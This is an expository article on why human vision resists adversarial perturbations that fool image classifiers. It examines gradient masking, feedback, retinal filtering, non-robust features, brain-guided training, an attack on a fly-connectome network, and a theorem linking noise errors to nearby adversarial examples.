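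The result also counts against the proposed link between meaningful changes and robustness, because the defended network had gradients that made sense to people yet was not very robust. Likewise, people may still be vulnerable to meaningless patterns, even though the perturbations that sway them most tend to contain recognisable features of another category.

### Is the brain like a masked network?

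Researchers first inferred that humans were robust in the same way they had for these defences, from the failure of an attack. The early human evidence also shows one of the warning signs. A competent attack should become more successful as its budget grows, but pictures designed on a standard network barely changed people's answers even at a norm of 30. Gaziv and colleagues succeeded at the same norm with a better guide network, which showed that the problem was the earlier attack.

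But masking and concealment are different obstacles. A masked system's response to small changes is too flat, jagged or random to guide an attacker, while concealment limits what the attacker can observe. A brain could respond smoothly to small changes and have useful gradients that nobody can read. Attackers beat the masked defences because they knew every weight and could replace the part that caused trouble, but they can't remove a stage of someone's visual cortex and run the rest.

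Masked networks also tend to be vulnerable to transfer attacks, because they are mostly ordinary networks with an added component that disrupts the gradients, and they keep the weaknesses of ordinary networks. If masking were all that protected people, pictures designed on standard networks should fool people too, but they hardly do. This is evidence against a simple version of the analogy between brains and masked networks, although a brain could have weaknesses that no ordinary network shares.

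We also can't infer from the poor record of defences how likely it is that human robustness is an illusion. Researchers publish defences that do well against the attacks they tried, and masking is an easy way to do well, but the human visual system wasn't selected for its performance against attacks like PGD.

Researchers could more directly measure how much concealment distorts the results. One team would treat a network like a monkey, giving a second team only noisy recordings of how about 20 of its units responded to a few thousand photographs. The second team would fit a surrogate to those responses, use it to design attacks, and estimate the units' adversarial sensitivity. The first team would then compare that estimate with the result of a white-box attack. In 2025, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues ran a related check on how precisely they could steer neurons, but they took the surrogate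 and the stand-in for the monkey from the same network, which is the easiest case.

Researchers would need to run this exercise on standard, adversarially trained and deliberately masked networks, including some that differ greatly from the surrogate. If the estimates were too low by a similar factor every time, researchers could cautiously apply that factor to the figures from real monkeys. They could not make this correction if the factor varied as widely as in the CIFAR-10 example, where the factors were 1.6 and 29.

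## Do feedback, eyes or learning make biological vision robust?

The brain's hidden inner states can't account for the whole gap in robustness between people and networks, so part of it probably comes from how biological vision works. Researchers have suggested several sources of protection, from feedback in the brain to the wiring of the retina. They usually test a suggestion by building the feature into a network and attacking that network. This can show that the feature makes networks harder to fool, but showing that it explains people's robustness requires separate evidence.

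### More time to look

Signals pass through most object-recognition networks once, from the first layer to the last. Elsayed and colleagues point out that visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. Later areas could use these connections to check a first guess against the picture's details and suppress those that don't fit. Feedback takes time, so the researchers used the interrupting patterns in their 2018 experiment to limit it. Because their pictures generally didn't influence people who had unlimited time, they suggested that feedback and sideways connections help make people robust. Their evidence about unhurried viewers was limited. For a spider that hurried viewers often called a snake, it came from an email survey of 13 participants.

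Gaziv and colleagues later found that their own perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This seems to contradict the idea that longer viewing protects people, but both results can be right.

One reason is that Gaziv and colleagues did not follow the pictures with patterns that would interrupt processing. The brain goes on processing a picture after it disappears, so all the viewing times they compared, even the shortest, probably left time for feedback.

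The perturbations also differed. Those from 2018 added weak evidence for the wrong class to a photograph that still clearly showed the original object. The most effective ones from 2023 changed the features that people use to recognise the object. More time helps a viewer weigh the evidence, but the viewer will identify the original object only if most of the evidence still favours it.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a viewer adds up brief samples of a photograph of a dog, each with noise of standard deviation 1. If the evidence for "dog" averages m per sample, the viewer is right after n samples with probability Φ(m√n), where Φ(x) is again the share of the bell curve below x.

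| Picture | Evidence per sample (m) | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Weak attack | 0.8 | 78.8% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Strong attack | −1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

The weak attack lowers the viewer's accuracy by 5 points after one sample and by less than 0.1 points after sixteen, but extra time never restores accuracy under the strong attack. Because the model contains no feedback, an attack that fades with time is only weak evidence that feedback protects people. Collecting more samples can produce the same fading.

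Networks that process an input repeatedly provide some further evidence. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, attacked RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video and refines its estimate over several rounds. RAFT withstood white-box attacks better with twelve rounds than with one or six. But the extra rounds gave no protection against transfer attacks or an attack that estimates gradients from queries. They also had little or inconsistent effect in versions of RAFT that received the coarser input of the fly model described below. If the extra rounds had removed weaknesses, all the attacks should have become less effective, so the rounds may only have made the gradient harder to follow.

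To test whether feedback makes vision robust, researchers could silence a later visual area in a monkey for a fraction of a second, just after the first wave of signals has passed, and measure whether designed perturbations then cause more errors than their flipped versions. This would be more direct than showing people the same pictures with and without interrupting patterns, which wouldn't settle the question because the patterns cut short both feedback and the collection of evidence.

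### What the eye filters out

The eye could remove a perturbation before it reaches the brain. Fine patterns near the edge of a large picture, for example, fall outside the region of sharp vision and have no effect. Each eye movement also changes how the eye samples the picture, so a pattern that misleads the viewer at one gaze position may not do so at another.

Reddy, Banburski and colleagues tested two features of this kind in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They sampled the picture densely near a fixation point and sparsely farther out, as the retina does, and gave their networks filters of several sizes at each distance. Both features made networks more robust to small perturbations, and the researchers checked that masked gradients weren't the reason.

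But the 2023 experiment suggests that people's robustness doesn't depend much on uneven resolution or eye movements. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on viewers, even though neither could have helped much. The pictures were about 6 degrees wide, so nearly all of each one fell in the region of sharp vision, and they disappeared after 200 milliseconds, about how long people take to start a deliberate eye movement. At 224 pixels across, the finest possible pattern had about 19 light-dark cycles per degree, and someone with normal eyesight can resolve about 30 if the contrast is high. The eye may still have weakened the finest and faintest patterns in the perturbations, because it needs more contrast to see fine detail.

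The wiring of the retina would work even during a brief glance. Gap junctions are direct electrical links between neighbouring cells, and they let current flow from a cell with a higher voltage to one with a lower voltage. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel, with the equation

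c × dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of cell i, Iᵢ is the current produced by light, and c is the cell's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards a resting value, E_L. The sum over neighbouring cells pulls their voltages together, so an isolated bright pixel partly spreads into its surroundings. The researchers simulated each picture for 300 milliseconds, took each cell's peak voltage, and passed these peaks to an ordinary network. They tested the system on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures.

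| Accuracy under attack | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal filter, one gradient step | 56.9% | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| Retinal filter, PGD | 47.5% | 68.4% | 43.6% |
| Filter and noisy training pictures, one gradient step | 75.7% | 69.9% | 79.4% |
| Filter and noisy training pictures, PGD | 83.1% | 69.1% | 85.0% |

Other ways of preprocessing the pictures, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy at about 10% under PGD. However, two of the three networks trained with noise did better against PGD than against a single-step attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Yue and colleagues found a more direct sign when they rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network and let the attack's gradient pass through it. The attacks then succeeded, and the advantage disappeared. They accept that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

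The lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina doesn't stop an attacker from modelling the retina and designing pictures that get past it. The attacker's gradient is a calculation of how the answer depends on the picture, and a computer can do it whether or not any nerve runs from the cortex to the eye. The argument that the retina could protect people because it receives no feedback confuses this calculation with a nerve signal, which the cortex would need to adjust the retina.

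Smoothing could still give some protection. If the retina reduces a fine pattern to a tenth of its strength, an attacker who relies on that pattern must make it ten times stronger. But the attacker can switch to coarser patterns, which pass through almost unchanged.

### Patterns that people ignore

People might also resist perturbations because they never learned to use the patterns that the perturbations alter. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made this case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For a task whose correct answer, y, is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

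average of y × f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the worst possible within the budget:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues contained useful features that weren't robust. Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs are full of them and that standard networks rely on them. They tested the idea like this:

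1. They gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a new label by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one in the list. Dogs became "frog", for example.
2. They used a standard network's gradients to change each picture slightly, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, so that the network favoured the new label.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and the new labels. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong.
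4. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible objects in the pictures, it would have labeled dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. It must have learned from the faint changes, so those changes carried information about what frogs look like in ordinary photographs. When the researchers chose the new labels at random instead of by a rule, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training.

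The account doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. The account also doesn't explain why people ignore the patterns. The eye may not resolve them, noise may obscure them, or people may have learned that the patterns are unreliable. People could also have weaknesses based on other patterns that they use but networks don't.

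### A lifetime of moving pictures

If people learn which patterns to ignore, they may learn it by watching the same object as conditions change. Networks usually learn from separate photographs, whereas a child sees the same dog for minutes at a time while the dog, the light and the child's head all move. A faint pattern that is correlated with dogs in a photo collection would probably not persist through those changes, while the shape of the dog's head would.

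A measure called straightness gives indirect support for this idea. Each frame of a video produces a list of activations in a network layer, so the whole video traces a path through the space of possible activations. If xₜ is the list for frame t, the step between frames is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature at that point is the angle between one step and the next:

cₜ = arccos[ (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ]

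The angle is zero for a straight path and 180 degrees for one that turns back on itself. Earlier experiments found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in raw pixel values, as Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) recount in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*.

Harrington and colleagues measured the same thing in networks. Standard image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels, while most adversarially trained ones made them straighter. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave steadier probabilities for the correct label from frame to frame. Networks built to withstand everyday corruptions did not straighten the paths, so the effect seems specific to adversarial robustness.

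Adversarial training therefore gives networks one property of human vision. These results leave open whether learning from continuous video would make a network robust, because the researchers didn't train networks to produce straight paths and then attack them. Networks adversarially trained to divide a scene into regions didn't show the same straightening, so the link may hold only for tasks whose answer stays the same over time.

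Experience with everyday movement may not protect vision against adversarial perturbations, because movement produces only some of the possible changes to an image, and a designed perturbation may resemble none of them. To protect against unfamiliar patterns, experience would have to teach the visual system something general, such as relying on shape.

### Training networks on brain data

Instead of guessing which feature of the brain matters, researchers can train a network to reproduce the brain's responses and see whether it becomes more robust. The usual method adds a second goal to ordinary training:

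total loss = loss for naming the object + λ × mismatch with the brain's responses

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, did this with recordings from monkey IT. Training on the recordings raised accuracy under attack on two sets of pictures, but with a budget of only 1/1020, a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The benefits carried over to pictures with a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT recordings.

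In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp. Ten people had seen 16,540 photographs while 17 electrodes recorded activity from the back of the head. The researchers trained 24 designs based on ResNet-50 to name each object and predict the EEG. The table compares the results for their most robust design with those of adversarial training. The gains are averages over several attack strengths, except in the last row.

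| Method | Attack | Gain in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| EEG training | PGD, ℓ2 norms of 0.07 to 1 | 8.0 points |
| EEG training | PGD, ℓ∞ budgets mostly of 0.001 or less | 4.4 points |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Six attacks, up to 1/255 or an ℓ2 norm of 0.6 | 35.9 points |
| Best defended network on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 73.7 points |

The tasks and attacks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gain from EEG is clearly much smaller. Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust. The link was strongest for signals between 90 and 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Signals this early probably reflect mainly the first pass through the visual system.

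Some of the gain did not depend on what the brain was representing. Networks trained on random numbers, or on shuffled EEG that no longer matched the pictures, also became somewhat more robust. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) report in *Monkey upload* that earlier studies using V1 recordings got comparable benefits from artificial noise with similar statistics. A second, difficult task may stop a network from relying too heavily on fragile details.

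Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, had cleaner controls. They fitted models to high-resolution brain scans, used them to predict how seven visual areas would respond to ImageNet photographs, and trained a separate ResNet-18 on the predictions for each area. Guidance from V1 and V2 improved robustness least, V4 improved it more, and the area farthest along the pathway improved it most. The order was much the same under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack. Networks guided by random or mismatched responses were about as fragile as the network without guidance. This is the best evidence that the content of the brain's responses matters, not just the extra training task.

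What the networks learned from those responses is harder to determine. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested one popular explanation for their robustness, that brain-guided networks rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine ones. Across the guided networks and their controls, robustness was almost perfectly correlated (0.98) with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per picture, which people need to recognise objects.

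But when the researchers trained new networks to rely on that band, by scrambling everything outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, robustness fell. Training that favoured coarser patterns improved robustness only modestly, though it changed which patterns the networks relied on far more than the brain data had. The preference for certain patterns therefore seems to be a side effect of learning from the brain rather than the source of the robustness.

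Other similarities to brains may also accompany robustness without causing it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that agreement with people on certain benchmarks is a good indicator of a network's robustness. Conversely, Qian and colleagues tested nine adversarially trained networks and found them no closer to monkey V4 and IT than standard ones, so a network can evidently become robust without becoming more like a brain in that respect.

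Brain-like representations may offer more protection than these small gains suggest. EEG and brain scans combine the signals of millions of neurons, and recordings from IT cover very few, so a network trained on them copies only roughly what the brain does. The gains would be more convincing if they kept growing as the recordings improved, with shuffled data as a control for each set of recordings.

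### An attack on a fly's wiring

Researchers have mapped much of the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system, but they can't copy the full wiring of a primate's. Garcia-Duran and colleagues used the fly map to run a white-box attack on FlyNet, a network with real biological wiring that has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections. The map fixes which neurons connect, how many synapses they share, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. Training on an animated film taught the network to estimate motion by adjusting only 734 other parameters.

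The researchers added a small decoder that used FlyNet's motion signals to judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly or miss it. They then followed the gradient to change the pattern on the object's surface until the decoder no longer predicted a hit. Unlike a perturbation added to a fixed picture, this pattern moved with the object through a simulated three-dimensional scene. Because the attack could change the whole surface, it tested for a weakness to visible, designed patterns rather than to imperceptible changes.

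The attack worked, and the researchers found out why by comparing it with a known illusion. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern swaps dark and light between frames, and flies, monkeys and people then see it move the opposite way. A classic model of motion detection explains this. Let Cᵢ be the brightness, relative to the average, at a point near the centre of the view, and Cⱼ the brightness at a neighbouring point farther out. The detector computes

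g = average of [ Cᵢ(t − τ) × Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) × Cᵢ(t) ]

where τ is a short delay. When a bright edge spreads outwards, it reaches i first and j a moment later. If both brightness values are +1, the first product is +1, and the detector signals an approaching object. If the contrast flips in between, Cⱼ becomes −1, the product becomes −1, and the detector signals that the object is shrinking.

The adversarial patterns also made g negative, without any flicker. To check whether a negative g was enough to cause the failure, the researchers designed patterns, without using FlyNet, that minimised g. The predicted probability of a hit fell to about 0.3 with these patterns, but stayed above 0.8 with patterns that maximised g. They also found equally unfamiliar patterns that restored the correct answer, so the network wasn't failing just because it had never seen such surfaces.

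The fly's wiring did not make FlyNet robust. Two control networks with the same kind of dynamics but without the detailed wiring were more robust under almost every perturbation, and FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every adversarial attack. Sparse wiring does save computation, and FlyNet needed about 150,000 times less of it than the largest version of RAFT. The comparison used only one trained network of each kind, and the control that matched FlyNet's number of connections had over 1.5 million adjustable parameters, so it can't fully isolate the effect of wiring.

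FlyNet shares a living fly's connections, its early motion circuit and that circuit's response to reverse-phi. It lacks the neurons that detect approaching objects and trigger escape, so the decoder replaces them. It also lacks spikes, random variation at synapses, chemical signals that change the circuit's overall state, and learning after training. Any of these could protect a real fly or expose it to other attacks. Garcia-Duran and colleagues present the patterns as predictions to test on animals. If flies failed to escape from an object carrying one of these patterns, the pattern would be among the first adversarial examples designed from an animal's wiring.

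### Are nearby errors unavoidable?

Some theorists argue that no feature of the eye or brain could remove adversarial examples entirely, because any imperfect classifier must have errors close to typical inputs. In 2019, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues put this in a precise form in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Take a photograph and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong, where μ is less than one half. At least half of all the noisy versions then lie within an ℓ2 distance

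d ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The proof looks for the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from typical noisy pictures. The best arrangement puts all the errors behind one flat boundary, the same worst case that gives randomised smoothing its guarantee. Any other arrangement brings them closer.

For a 224 × 224 colour picture and σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical norm of about 39, and the theorem gives these limits:

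| Share of noisy versions misnamed | Half of them lie this close to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 |

Changing every pixel by 1/255 has a norm of 1.52, so all of these distances are too small to see. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but more dimensions make the noise larger while the distance to an error stays the same. A classifier can therefore look very robust to noise and still have errors very nearby. The theorem still applies if the eye discards fine detail, because the formula holds equally for the dimensions that remain.

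The theorem assumes a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, so whether it applies to people depends on what counts as an error. In the 2023 experiment, people misnamed 13.4% of pictures with random noise, but many of those errors may have been chance slips that the same person wouldn't repeat. A slip can happen on any picture, so it doesn't show that the person would usually misname that picture. For a person, μ should be the share of noisy versions that the person would misname most of the time, which could be zero.

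The theorem also applies only to noisy pictures, so it doesn't show that a clean photograph is close to an error. A classifier could be right about every picture within 38.9 of a photograph and wrong about everything farther away. It would misname a few percent of the noisy versions, and the rest would lie very close to an error, but no change smaller than 38.9 to the photograph itself would cause one. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues found that real networks instead have errors about as close to clean pictures as a flat boundary would imply. Nobody knows the shape of the boundaries in human vision.

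To withstand every change with a norm of 3 to a typical noisy picture at σ = 0.1, people would have to misname fewer than one noisy version in 10¹⁹⁷. No experiment could confirm such a low error rate by counting errors, but one could easily refute it. Researchers could show people thousands of noisy versions of an easily recognised photograph, then repeat the ones they got wrong, mixed in with other pictures. If one version in a thousand reliably fooled a viewer, half of the noisy versions would lie within a norm of about 0.3 of a picture that fools the same viewer.
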